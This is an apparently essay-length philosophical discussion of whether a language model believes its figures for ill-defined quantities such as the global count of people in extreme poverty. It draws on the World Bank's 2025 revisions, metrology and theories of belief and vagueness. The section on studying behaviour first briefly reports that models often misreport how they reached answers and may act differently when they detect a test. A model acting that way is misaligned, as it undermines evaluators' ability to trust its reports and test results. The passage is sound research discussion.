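# What justifies saying that an AI model believes a figure for an ill-defined quantity

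## What makes a quantity ill-defined?

An *ill-defined quantity* is one whose description leaves open what to count or how to count it, so several values are defensible even for someone who knows all the facts. Examples include the number of people living in extreme poverty, the number of protests in a country last year, and the share of misinformation in what people read online. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily give figures for all of these. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such systems have beliefs at all. Even if they do, it is unclear what would justify calling one of these figures the model's belief, because a belief about a number seems to need some fact for the number to be about, and people disagree about which fact that is in these cases.

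The official count of people in extreme poverty recently changed a great deal, although the facts behind it did not. In June 2025 the World Bank (2025) raised its count for 2022 from 713 million people to 838 million, or from 9.0 to 10.5 percent of the world's population.

### The 2025 revision of the poverty count

Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the World Bank's count of people in extreme poverty combines an estimate of how much people everywhere consume with an international poverty line. The Bank estimates consumption from household surveys and converts local currencies into a common unit using purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates built to equalise what money buys. It sets the poverty line at the median of the national poverty lines of low-income countries. Everyone whose consumption falls below that line counts as extremely poor.

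The June update changed the line, the price data and the surveys all at once.

The international poverty line went from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the new price data alone would have raised it by about $0.35, to $2.50. Most of the other $0.50 came from low-income countries raising their own national lines. Several had improved their surveys, which now recorded spending that the older ones missed, such as food eaten away from home. Statisticians in these countries typically calculate the national line from the cost of basic needs, using survey data, so higher recorded consumption raised the line. Burkina Faso's line rose from $2.16 to $3.04, and because it was the median of the 23 countries the Bank used, that figure, rounded, is now the international line.

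The new prices also raised measured consumption in low-income countries by about 21 percent on average, while US inflation over the same years was 11 percent, so poor households could apparently buy somewhat more than the Bank had thought.

India's new survey lowered the count further. The older method asked families to recall 30 days of spending on everything. The newer one asks about 7 days for perishable goods, a year for a few rare purchases and 30 days for the rest, and it records more consumption. According to Data For India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India*, this change alone lowered the country's extreme poverty rate for 2011–12 from 23 to 16 percent.

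The Bank's factsheet divides the rise in the line by cause, in dollars, but it divides the extra 125 million people by region, with 45 million fewer extremely poor people in South Asia and 111 million more in Sub-Saharan Africa. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025), the Bank's working paper on the revision, puts the net effect of prices, line and surveys at some 125 million. An Indian government factsheet that cites this paper, the Press Information Bureau's *India's Poverty Story Transformed* (2025), does divide the change in people by cause, attributing an increase of 226 million to the new line and a decrease of 125 million to India's revised data. Those two figures leave a net rise of 101 million, so either something else added about 24 million or the factsheet's figures are simplified. I would use them only for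 the rough sizes.

Our World in Data's figures for 2024 separate the effects more cleanly. The table shows these figures alongside the Bank's later revisions of the 2024 count.

| Data used | Poverty line per day | People below it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | $2.15 (2017 prices) | 692 million |
| June 2025 | $2.38 (the old line plus inflation) | about 540 million |
| June 2025 | $3.00 (2021 prices) | 817 million |
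| September 2025 | $3.00 | 839 million |
| March 2026 | $3.00 | 847 million |
| September 2026 | $3.00 | 824 million |

In September 2025 the World Bank added a Nigerian survey and a new method for predicting poverty in countries without data (World Bank 2025). In March 2026 it added a survey from Pakistan (World Bank 2026), and by September its estimate was back down to 824 million (World Bank 2026). Over fifteen months of new evidence and improved methods, the count of poor people stayed within a range of 30 million. With the data held fixed, setting the poverty line at $3.00 instead of $2.38 changes the count by 277 million.

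The Bank would object to the word "choosing". It holds that its method has not changed since 1990, and World Bank economists write that the higher line reflects better measurement of basic needs, not greater ambition. Our World in Data describes the line as having risen in real terms. Both descriptions are accurate, because they hold different things constant. Whether the 2025 data raise or lower the count for 2024 therefore depends on what "extreme poverty" means. They showed that the old count was 125 million too low if it means falling short of basic needs as the poorest countries define them, but about 150 million too high if it means being unable to afford what $2.15 bought in 2017.

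### Unknown, undefined, disputed, unmeasurable

Compare the question whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Fix an instant, a rule for what counts as a star and a boundary for the galaxy. The answer is then yes or no, and nobody will ever find out which. This quantity is definite but unknown, and the only thing missing is evidence. (Without those stipulations the example leaks a little. One gas cloud on the verge of becoming a star would flip the answer, though it would not trouble an astronomer who wants the total to the nearest ten billion. How well defined a quantity has to be depends on how precise an answer someone wants.)

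More evidence alone would not settle how many people live in extreme poverty, because the term has several *admissible definitions* that give different counts. An admissible definition is a defensible way of making the term precise. Some of the choices among them are routine, such as which year's prices to use or whether to record income or consumption. A committee could settle these by convention without giving anyone reason to feel wronged.

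Other choices involve disputes about values. The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports a United Nations count of 1.2 billion people in "acute" poverty, which the UN's development chief described in terms of hunger, missed schooling and a lack of clean water or electricity. Someone might prefer that count to the Bank's because they disagree with the Bank about which deprivations matter, even if they accept its arithmetic.

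Some quantities have no measuring procedure. Sometimes the obstacle is only practical. The share of false claims in everything people told one another in private last week could be defined quite tightly, but it can't be measured because nobody records those conversations. The problem is more fundamental for a quantity such as the total grief a war has caused. Grief has no agreed unit, and devising a procedure to measure it would partly decide what the number meant.

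A single quantity can belong to several of these classes. Extreme poverty has rival technical definitions and also involves a dispute about value. Once someone adopts all of the Bank's rules, the number of people below $3.00 is definite, but the exact figure is still unknown. The Bank has no usable poverty estimate for 47 economies, so it predicts one for each from other information about the country.

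### Why better measurement cannot remove the uncertainty

In metrology, the study of measurement, a *measurand* is the quantity that someone intends to measure. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *definitional uncertainty* as the part of measurement uncertainty that results from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". The committee adds that, in practice, no measurement of that quantity can have less uncertainty than this.

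The diameter of a worn coin is ill-defined because the coin is not round, so "the diameter" does not pick out one line across it. A calliper gives 24.1 millimetres across one axis and 24.3 across another. A better calliper gives 24.112 and 24.307, and the gap is about as wide as before. Better instruments reduce the error in each reading, but they cannot settle which reading counts as the diameter.

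The same holds for poverty. A perfect record of everything that every person on Earth consumed in 2024 would eliminate errors from sampling and faulty memory. It would give an exact number of people below $2.38 and a larger exact number below $3.00, but the gap between the two numbers would remain.

Adding detail to the definition can narrow the gap, though the JCGM notes that any change in the detail brings a different definitional uncertainty. "People consuming less than $3.00 a day in 2021 international dollars, by the Bank's rules" is a far more definite quantity than "people in extreme poverty", but it is also a different quantity, and someone who asked about extreme poverty may not have had it in mind.

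### Loose concepts and contested ones

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the social scientist Norman Bradburn give one explanation of why some concepts have so many admissible definitions in *A Theory of Measurement* (2011). They call many social concepts *Ballung* concepts, after a German word for "cluster" that the philosopher Otto Neurath had used. The things that fall under a Ballung concept resemble one another in various ways but share no single feature that makes them members. For example, poverty can involve hunger, debt, bad housing, illness or dependence on relatives, and two poor people may have few of these in common.

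Cartwright and Bradburn say a measure needs three parts that fit one another. The *characterisation* specifies what the concept covers. The *representation* is a mathematical form, such as a yes-or-no category, a single number or a table of several indicators. The *procedures* are rules for obtaining a value in the field.

The Bank's measure has all of them. It characterises extreme poverty as a lack of means by the standards of the poorest countries, represents it as a headcount below a threshold, and calculates the count from surveys, price data and a median of national poverty lines. Each step leaves something out. A headcount, for example, treats a person on $2.95 a day the same as a person on $1.00. The steps may also fit together poorly. According to an article in The India Forum (2025), national statistical offices use different nutrient targets and reference populations, which makes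 their poverty lines incomparable. If that is right, the Bank's median combines lines that can't be compared, and the procedure does not produce the common standard that the characterisation implies.

None of this makes the measure bad, because any precise version of a Ballung concept has to leave out part of the cluster, and which part can be left out depends on the purpose. The problem arises when people use the name of the whole concept for a figure made for one purpose.

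A concept can be loose without being disputed, as "bad weather" is. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that disputes over some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are both endless and reasonable. Such a concept expresses a judgement of worth and has several parts that people can rank differently. It also stays open to revision as circumstances change, and its users know that others contest their use of it. Gallie further required that rival users trace the concept back to a shared exemplar, an original achievement that they all admire.

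Poverty fits this account only in part, because it names a lack rather than an achievement and has no exemplar. But the central idea still applies. Calling people poor usually suggests that somebody ought to do something about it, so people's views about where the line belongs follow their views about what is owed. An article on GlobalDev argues for a global line of $21.50 a day, about ten times the Bank's old one. (The same article calls the Bank's June 2025 lines "just inflation updates", which the Bank's own breakdown of the $3.00 line contradicts, so even specialists lose track of which definition is in force.) Our World in Data calculates that a line near $30, typical of rich countries, would count 80 percent of humanity as poor. The Bank could not settle this disagreement by decree, as a standards body can settle how to measure a coin, and people who kept arguing after such a decree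 would not be confused.

### How a language model comes to give a figure

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text. It predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Developers then turn the model into an assistant by training it further on data that includes examples and ratings of good answers.

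A *prompt* is the text that a user supplies. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because of this random draw, the same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers often sample many answers to the same question. In computing the probabilities, the model produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which researchers with access to the model can record and analyse.

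A model's token probabilities are probabilities for how a text continues, and not necessarily degrees of belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "the number of people in extreme poverty is about" a model gives "700" a probability of 0.5 and "800" a probability of 0.3. Part of this spread may reflect uncertainty about the facts, but part may come from the different poverty lines in use, and part from writers' habits of rounding.

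The training text makes this worse because text written since 1990 contains counts made under six different poverty lines. The World Bank's *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty* (2025) lists revisions in 2001, 2008, 2015, 2022 and 2025, after the original $1 line of 1990. A newspaper sentence about "extreme poverty" often does not mention which line it uses. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which gives them newer figures but does not settle which one to use.

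Suppose someone asks a model "How many people live in extreme poverty?" and it replies "About 700 million." This is an *unqualified figure*, the number a model gives when the question does not specify a definition. It might be a belief, in whatever sense a model can have one. It might be a remembered statistic, a number that often followed similar words in the training text and has no connection to anything else the model can output about poverty. The figure may depend on the old poverty line of $2.15 a day, even though the reply doesn't mention it, in which case a question that mentioned $3.00 would have produced a figure above 800 million. Or the number may be an accident of the prompt, and slightly different wording or an earlier question about hunger would have produced a different one.

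The reply reads the same in every case, and more than one of the possibilities can be true at once. Most people who believe that about 700 million people are extremely poor are also just recalling a statistic, and few of them could name the poverty line it is based on.

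## What must be true of a system for it to believe something?

Knowing that a model's figure is a remembered statistic does not settle whether the model believes it, and philosophers disagree about what would. Some look for the right kind of internal state. Others look at how the system tends to behave, or ask whether attributing beliefs to it best explains what it does.

Whether a model believes its figure depends on whether language models have beliefs at all and whether this particular figure expresses one. If models have no beliefs, the figure cannot express one. But proving that they have beliefs would not show that a model believes its poverty count of "about 700 million". People have beliefs, yet they can state a number without expressing one, as when a quiz contestant guesses or a civil servant quotes the official count. Similarly, a model that gave a different poverty count every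 time might still believe that Paris is in France, so a failure on one figure does not show that models lack beliefs in general.

### The objection that a model only predicts text

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence ...". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that this infers how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, yet humans came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a physics textbook, where a system that has picked up some physics can predict the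 next word more easily.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the inference the "redescription fallacy". They add that developers train chatbots further after the prediction stage, so the training rewarded more than predicting text.

The two explanations may not compete. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that most people accept both a neural and a psychological explanation of the same human action. Completing "2 + 2 =" is likewise both a prediction and a piece of arithmetic. They do think the explanations compete in some cases, such as when a model describes conscious experience. The training text contains countless descriptions of this kind, which is plausibly enough to explain why a model can produce them whether or not it has any experiences.

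The reply answers the general objection, but it only removes a reason for denying that models have beliefs. It is also weaker for an ill-defined quantity. Writers nearly all agree about the capital of France, and they are right, so tracking the truth is an efficient way to predict what they will write. Writers on extreme poverty use figures based on different poverty lines. A system could predict those figures efficiently and accurately by tracking which sort of text gives which figure, without taking any of them to be the true count.

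### Belief as an internal state

*Representationalism*, a view associated with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, holds that a system believes something if it has an internal state that represents that thing and plays the right causal role. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions. The state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does next.

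A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and it is hard to explain how it could be. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies but occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever sets it off, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Most theorists avoid this result by appealing to function. The frog's ancestors survived because the state helped them catch flies, so the state is mistaken when a bee sets it off. Training could give a model's internal states functions in a similar way.

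An ill-defined quantity raises the same problem as the frog example. Suppose a model has an internal state that produces the reply "about 700 million". If the state represents the number of people below the old poverty line of $2.15 a day, it matches the World Bank's count from before June 2025. If it represents the number below $3.00, it is more than 100 million too low. Training rewarded the model for predicting texts that used either line, and often texts that named no line, so the state's function does not obviously determine which number it represents.

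Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations, partly from experiments in which researchers read and alter a model's activations. They are less sure that these representations play the role of beliefs. Slightly rewording a prompt can change a model's output a great deal, and a state that doesn't stably guide behaviour may not count as a belief even if it represents something. They still expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than others will, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. For the figure of 700 million, a representationalist would want to find a state with that content that affects more than the reply that gives the figure.

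### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that whether a system believes something depends on its dispositions, not its internal structure. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to say it, act on it, draw conclusions from it and feel surprise if it proves false. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts are disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. Their brains produce these dispositions, but a creature with a quite different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. His practical argument is that people care about each other's beliefs because they care about what others will do, feel and infer, and seldom about the mechanisms that produce this behavior, feeling and thought.

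Because feelings are part of the pattern, a system with no conscious experience would be at best a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect agreement on whether AI systems are conscious, so he introduces "belief*", with an asterisk, for the pattern without its conscious part. His conditions for belief* in a language model are easy to apply to the poverty figure:

- The model consistently gives about 700 million when someone asks directly.
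- It often gives the figure, or something that agrees with it, when the figure bears on another topic, such as the cost of ending extreme poverty.
- It rarely denies the figure or claims not to know it.
- It combines the figure with other things it believes*, so that it puts the share of humanity at about one person in twelve.
- It keeps doing all this unless someone presents new evidence.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. Asked which element stands two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He made an exception for common knowledge such as the capital of France, where models answered consistently and drew the right inferences. He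 did not want to draw a sharp line between the two kinds of case.

Both models are now old. A more capable model should settle on the correct answer to the question about manganese, but the question about waffles has no correct answer, so the facts would not make a better model's answers converge. An unqualified figure for extreme poverty is an intermediate case, because the facts rule out most numbers but leave several possible.

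### Belief as the best interpretation

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each defended a version. Grzankowski and colleagues take from Davidson and Lewis the idea that to have a mind is to be interpretable as a largely rational creature with largely true beliefs. They take from Dennett the idea that we are justified in attributing beliefs to a system as long as doing so helps us predict what it will do.

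Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Someone who opens a tap because they want a drink probably believes that water will come out, but a plumber looking for a fault might open the same tap and believe the opposite. Similarly, a model's reply of "about 700 million" is evidence that it believes the figure only if we assume that it aims to tell the truth. A model that aimed to please the user or to sound like a textbook might give the same reply.

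Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models behave in the organised way that interpretationism requires. As evidence for this, they cite programs in which a language model writes and repairs software over many steps. It is natural to say that such a program believes a certain file contains the error and wants the tests to pass. As evidence against it, users set these programs' goals, sessions often begin with no memory of earlier ones, and training may leave a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of aims. They again see the instability of the outputs as the most serious threat.

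They suggest two ways to meet it. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, which a later section discusses. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion preserves the claim that models have beliefs, but it weakens the case that any particular figure expresses one.

Other philosophers are more willing to say that models have beliefs. According to Millière and Buckner, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald would credit models with beliefs and intentions if doing so gives the most tractable explanation of their behaviour. They were responding to models' apparent ability to invent names for new things, such as parts of a picture that a model has just made out of typed characters. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. They argue that people can reliably recognise when someone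 is answering a question, that chatbots plainly do answer questions, and that nobody can answer a question without having beliefs and intentions. But a quiz contestant who guesses also answers the question, and may not believe the answer. So even if the argument shows that a model has some beliefs, it would take more to show that the model believes the figure of 700 million.

### Why interpretation starts with obvious questions

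Davidson held that an interpreter must begin by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, which is known as the *principle of charity*. The interpreter needs this assumption because someone who hears a sentence in an unknown language has to work out both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and can't learn either from the sentence alone. If the speaker says it while looking out at heavy rain, the interpreter can assume that the speaker believes it is raining, and so has a first guess at what the words mean.

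That only works where the answer is obvious to both the interpreter and the speaker. Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody would begin with the speaker's views on monetary policy or quantum computing. An interpreter who has learned the speaker's words from talk about rain and chairs can then discover that the speaker is wrong about many harder things.

With the poverty figure, the interpreter again knows neither which definition the model's words express nor what the model believes about the count. A reply of 700 million is roughly right by the World Bank's old poverty line, 820 million by its new one, and 1.2 billion by the United Nations' measure of acute poverty. A charitable interpreter could make any of these replies true by choosing the definition that fits it, so charity no longer helps the interpreter work out which definition, if any, the model was using.

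Lewis proposed a different form of charity, in which the interpreter also attributes the errors that anyone would have made with the same evidence and training. This works slightly better here, because any text written before June 2025 used the older lines, and 700 million is a natural answer for a system that learned largely from such text. But a system that merely repeats that text would be just as likely to give that answer.

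### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

Economists can find out how likely a person thinks something is by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Researchers can, however, record and alter everything inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the model marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses those marks to produce its output. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like.

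*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Beliefs are worth attributing only if they help explain why the model performs so well, and false beliefs rarely would. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, as Lewis's form of charity suggests. They decided against this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth and explains less of the model's success.

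*Coherence* requires the beliefs to fit together. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a credence of 0.95, it should give the negation about 0.05, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the credence. The method of measurement should also work for sentences joined by "and" or "or". Coherence matters partly because theories of rational belief usually require degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. It also matters because nobody could say what a model believed about seven and two if it accepted "seven is larger than two" and rejected "two is smaller than or equal to seven".

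*Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants. This matters because researchers want to discover what a model believes about things they can't check. Herrmann and Levinstein call this criterion pragmatic, since a model might track the truth piecemeal, which would be of little use to anyone trying to read its beliefs.

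*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text, because beliefs guide action. In one illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. A researcher then alters the model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the representation.

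A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does overall, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. Even humans aren't perfectly coherent. But no single criterion is enough. Many properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners, so a measurement could pick up one of those instead of truth. Several of these properties also pass coherence tests.

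Herrmann and Levinstein admit that accuracy can't be tested on disputed claims. Their examples include "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will", and they concede that people would very much like to know what models think about these questions.

The same limit applies to an unqualified figure for extreme poverty. Researchers can test a model's accuracy on the number of people living below $3.00 a day, because the World Bank publishes an estimate, and they could do the same for every other admissible definition. Even if the model passed all these tests, the results would not show which number it believes, if any, when the question names no definition.

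Coherence is an easier requirement to keep, because a model can violate it whatever the right answer is. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that thinks both "even" and "odd" are probable has made a mistake. Similarly, a model shouldn't give a credence of 0.7 to "more than 750 million people are extremely poor" and 0.6 to "750 million or fewer people are extremely poor". But the model might have applied the $3.00 poverty line to one sentence and the $2.15 line to the other. Each credence could then be sensible, and the two would seem incoherent only because the sentences were interpreted using different definitions of extreme poverty.

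Relying on uniformity can lead researchers to mistake a published figure for a model's belief. They look for the model's representation of truth on settled questions, then apply the same method to disputed ones. If the method has instead picked up "what official sources publish", nobody could tell this apart from truth on questions about capital cities. On extreme poverty, however, the method would return the World Bank's figure, and researchers would report that the model believes it.

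The requirement that a system use what it believes applies best to ill-defined quantities, though in a weaker form. In the umbrella case, part of the evidence is that the advice gets worse. When a model moves from one defensible poverty count to another, no one can say that its advice got worse. A researcher can still check whether the model's other outputs change to match, for example whether its estimate of the cost of ending extreme poverty rises with its count.

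### Can anyone read a degree of belief from a model?

Researchers often report a model's confidence as a number, and many treat that number as the model's *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about this practice.

Their *semantic* claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. These researchers support their statements with experimental evidence, as people do when they think there is a fact to discover. Many also say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and warn that a model could produce well-calibrated probabilities merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That warning would make no sense if they cared only about getting useful numbers.

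The *metaphysical* claim is that models may well have credences, or degrees of belief, but the evidence is inconclusive. Credences would explain some of what models can do, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too. Researchers can use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. This suggests that the model has some attitude towards the sentence, but that attitude need not be a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees.

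The *epistemic* claim is the sceptical one. Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods of measuring them may not track them. If so, most published statements about models' credences could be false.

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask how confident it is. But the reply is sampled at random, so a single report may differ from the credence by chance.

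Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer a credence of about 0.95. The trouble is that the counts depend on settings the user chooses. One of them is the *temperature*, T, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. If the model gives token k a score of x_k, its probability is

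p_k = e^(x_k/T) / (e^(x_1/T) + e^(x_2/T) + … + e^(x_N/T)),

where N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Take a model that, at a temperature of 1, gives "700" a probability of 0.5, "800" a probability of 0.3 and one other figure the remaining 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "700" rises to 0.66, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 0.42. Nothing inside the model has changed.

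Keeling and Street accept that researchers could avoid this distortion by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens. They still object that nobody has explained why the spread of answers should match the model's credence. When the quantity is ill-defined, a model that answers 700 million in 60 trials and 820 million in 40 might be sure of both counts and unsure only which definition to use.

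The last method reads the probabilities of tokens directly. A researcher asks a yes-or-no question about some claim and computes

credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P(yes) is the total probability of "yes" and all words that mean the same, and P(no) is the equivalent for "no". This leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. Putting them back in doesn't help much, because there is no obvious way to merge a 70 percent probability of "yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably" into one number. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, although the claim stays the same.

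How far this scepticism is justified depends on the account of belief. Keeling and Street take credences to be real mental states that cause behaviour, so their account requires some mechanism linking the state to the answers. On Schwitzgebel's account, a stable tendency to give certain answers is part of believing, so there is much less reason to require a separate mechanism. Sensitivity to wording remains a problem on either account.

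### The case for studying behaviour first

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) objects to starting with a model's internals. Its argument borrows from a debate in neuroscience about weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produce signals that cover a smaller part of the body. This observation led them to apply narrower signals, and they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise not have known to look for.

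For language models, the worry is that a *probe*, a small separate model that reads some property from the activations, is not precise enough to distinguish belief from similar states. Friedman and Duede's main example is acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To *accept* a claim, in his sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An aid official may plan a budget around the World Bank's count because the budget rules require it, while privately thinking the true number is far higher. What someone accepts can be fairly coherent, apply across many subjects and guide action, so it could meet much the same criteria as a belief. The difference appears only when circumstances change, because acceptance shifts with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay largely the same from one setting to another.

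A model could easily be in the official's position. It may give the Bank's figure because users usually want the official number, and researchers could not discover this by reading its activations during a single reply. Friedman and Duede would have researchers observe the model across many kinds of conversation, varying the purpose of the question, the developer's instructions, the tools available and what the user said earlier.

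In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein chose to start with models' internals. They thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did not engage in long-term planning. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long software projects. But Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models often misreport how they reached an answer and might act differently when they detect a test. They still want researchers to study the internals, after using behaviour to decide what to look for.

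When a quantity is ill-defined, it helps to question a model before probing its internals. A researcher who trains a probe to find a model's count of the extremely poor assumes that the model has a single count. The researcher can check that assumption first, with little effort, by asking the model for this count under several definitions of extreme poverty and then under none.

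## What can be believed when a question has no settled answer?

A model might give a consistent poverty count under each definition a researcher names, but no consistent count when the researcher names none. This inconsistency is evidence that the model lacks a belief only if someone who had a belief would answer differently, and philosophers disagree about what even a well-informed person should believe when no definition is specified.

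Suppose you know everyone's height to the millimetre, including Frida's, and she is a borderline case of a tall person. In *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, Santorio and Williams (2022) ask what attitude you should take to the claim "Frida is tall". You have all the relevant information, but the claim is *indeterminate*, meaning it is neither determinately true nor determinately false. "More than 750 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2024" is also indeterminate if $3.00 a day and the old line adjusted for inflation are both admissible poverty lines. About 817 million people were below the first and about 540 million were below the second.

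Some philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, deny that borderline cases are special. On their view, *epistemicism*, there is an exact height at which people become tall, but nobody can find out what it is. "Frida is tall" would then be like the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and a credence of about a half would be unremarkable. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, calls this position "beyond belief". He thinks it blurs the distinction, which science needs, between questions that nobody can answer and questions that have no answer. There are facts about the inside of a black hole, even if we may never learn some of them, but there doesn't seem to be a hidden fact about whether a moderately wealthy man is rich. An epistemicist about poverty would have to say that there is one correct poverty line, which the World Bank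 might never find. That is hard to accept when the Bank takes its threshold from the median of 23 national lines.

### Rejecting both the claim and its negation

Field's own answer is that if you are sure a claim is indeterminate, you should have almost no confidence in it, and almost none in its negation either. He sets the degree of belief in a claim, Q(A), equal to the probability that the claim is determinately true:

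Q(A) = P(determinately A).

Here P is an ordinary probability function, which Field uses only to calculate Q. Suppose you know little about Sam's finances, and you give a probability of 0.3 to his being determinately rich, 0.2 to his being determinately not rich and 0.5 to his being borderline. Your degree of belief that he is rich is then 0.3, and that he isn't, 0.2. These add up to 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is your confidence that he is borderline. If you became certain that he is borderline, both degrees of belief would fall to zero. You would still fully believe "Sam is rich or Sam is not rich", because that is a truth of logic.

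This explains why it seems misguided to wonder whether a man is rich when he is a borderline case. When someone has a credence of 0.5, there is normally something left to find out, but here there is nothing more to learn about whether he is rich.

Field gives the example of mass and weight. Before Newton, nobody distinguished the two, so "heavier than" did not determinately mean either "has more mass than" or "has more weight than". If an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than one on Earth, there is no fact about which is "heavier" in the old sense. If it has more of both, it is determinately heavier. Poverty counts work the same way. On Field's account, a person who knows both counts for 2024 should fully believe that more than 500 million people were extremely poor, because that is true by either poverty line, but should reject both "more than 750 million" and "750 million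 or fewer".

A researcher who tested a model's coherence, as Herrmann and Levinstein propose, would therefore record an error if the model gave each of those two claims a credence of 0.05. But Field would regard the same answers as those of a well-informed believer.

### Middling credence

Many people would rather say that they half believe Frida is tall. Nicholas J. J. Smith, who has worked out a detailed account of this idea, holds that truth comes in degrees, so "Frida is tall" might be true to degree 0.5. On his account, a degree of belief is an *expected truth value*, the average of a claim's possible degrees of truth, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose you don't know Don's height, but you think there is a 0.8 chance that it makes "Don is tall" true to degree 0.4 and a 0.2 chance that it makes the claim true to degree 0.6. Your degree of belief should be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 =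 0.44. When every claim is either true or false, the formula reduces to ordinary probability, so it covers both uncertainty and vagueness.

It also has the odd consequence that people should sometimes half believe a contradiction. In most theories with degrees of truth, a conjunction is exactly as true as its less true part. If "Frida is tall" is true to degree 0.5, then so is "Frida is tall and Frida is not tall", and anyone who knows her height should half believe it.

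Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that Smith's formula leaves too little room for people to differ. Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, and Tek is a borderline case of "tall". Bob applies the word a little more generously, so it would be natural to say that his degree of belief that Tek is tall is higher than Cam's. But since neither is uncertain about Tek's height, the formula gives both of them the same number, the degree to which "Tek is tall" is actually true. A defender might reply that ordinary probability also relies on objective truth values. Keefe answers that with ordinary probability, the person's own judgement decides how likely each possibility is, whereas in Bob and Cam's case nothing in the formula depends on either of them.

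Smith understands a degree of belief as the strength of someone's tendency to act as if the claim were true. Keefe doubts that this tendency follows degrees of truth. Someone who wants coffee may have no inclination to drink a mixture halfway between coffee and tea, and may not become steadily keener as the mixture gets closer to coffee. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) also argues against Smith that two rational people can have the same preferences and overall degree of belief and yet decide differently, because one is uncertain and the other faces vagueness.

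Like Bob and Cam, two economists in the poverty debate could know every count and still disagree about how well $3.00 a day captures extreme poverty. An account of their beliefs should allow for this disagreement, but Smith's formula does not.

### Suspending judgement, or doing as one likes

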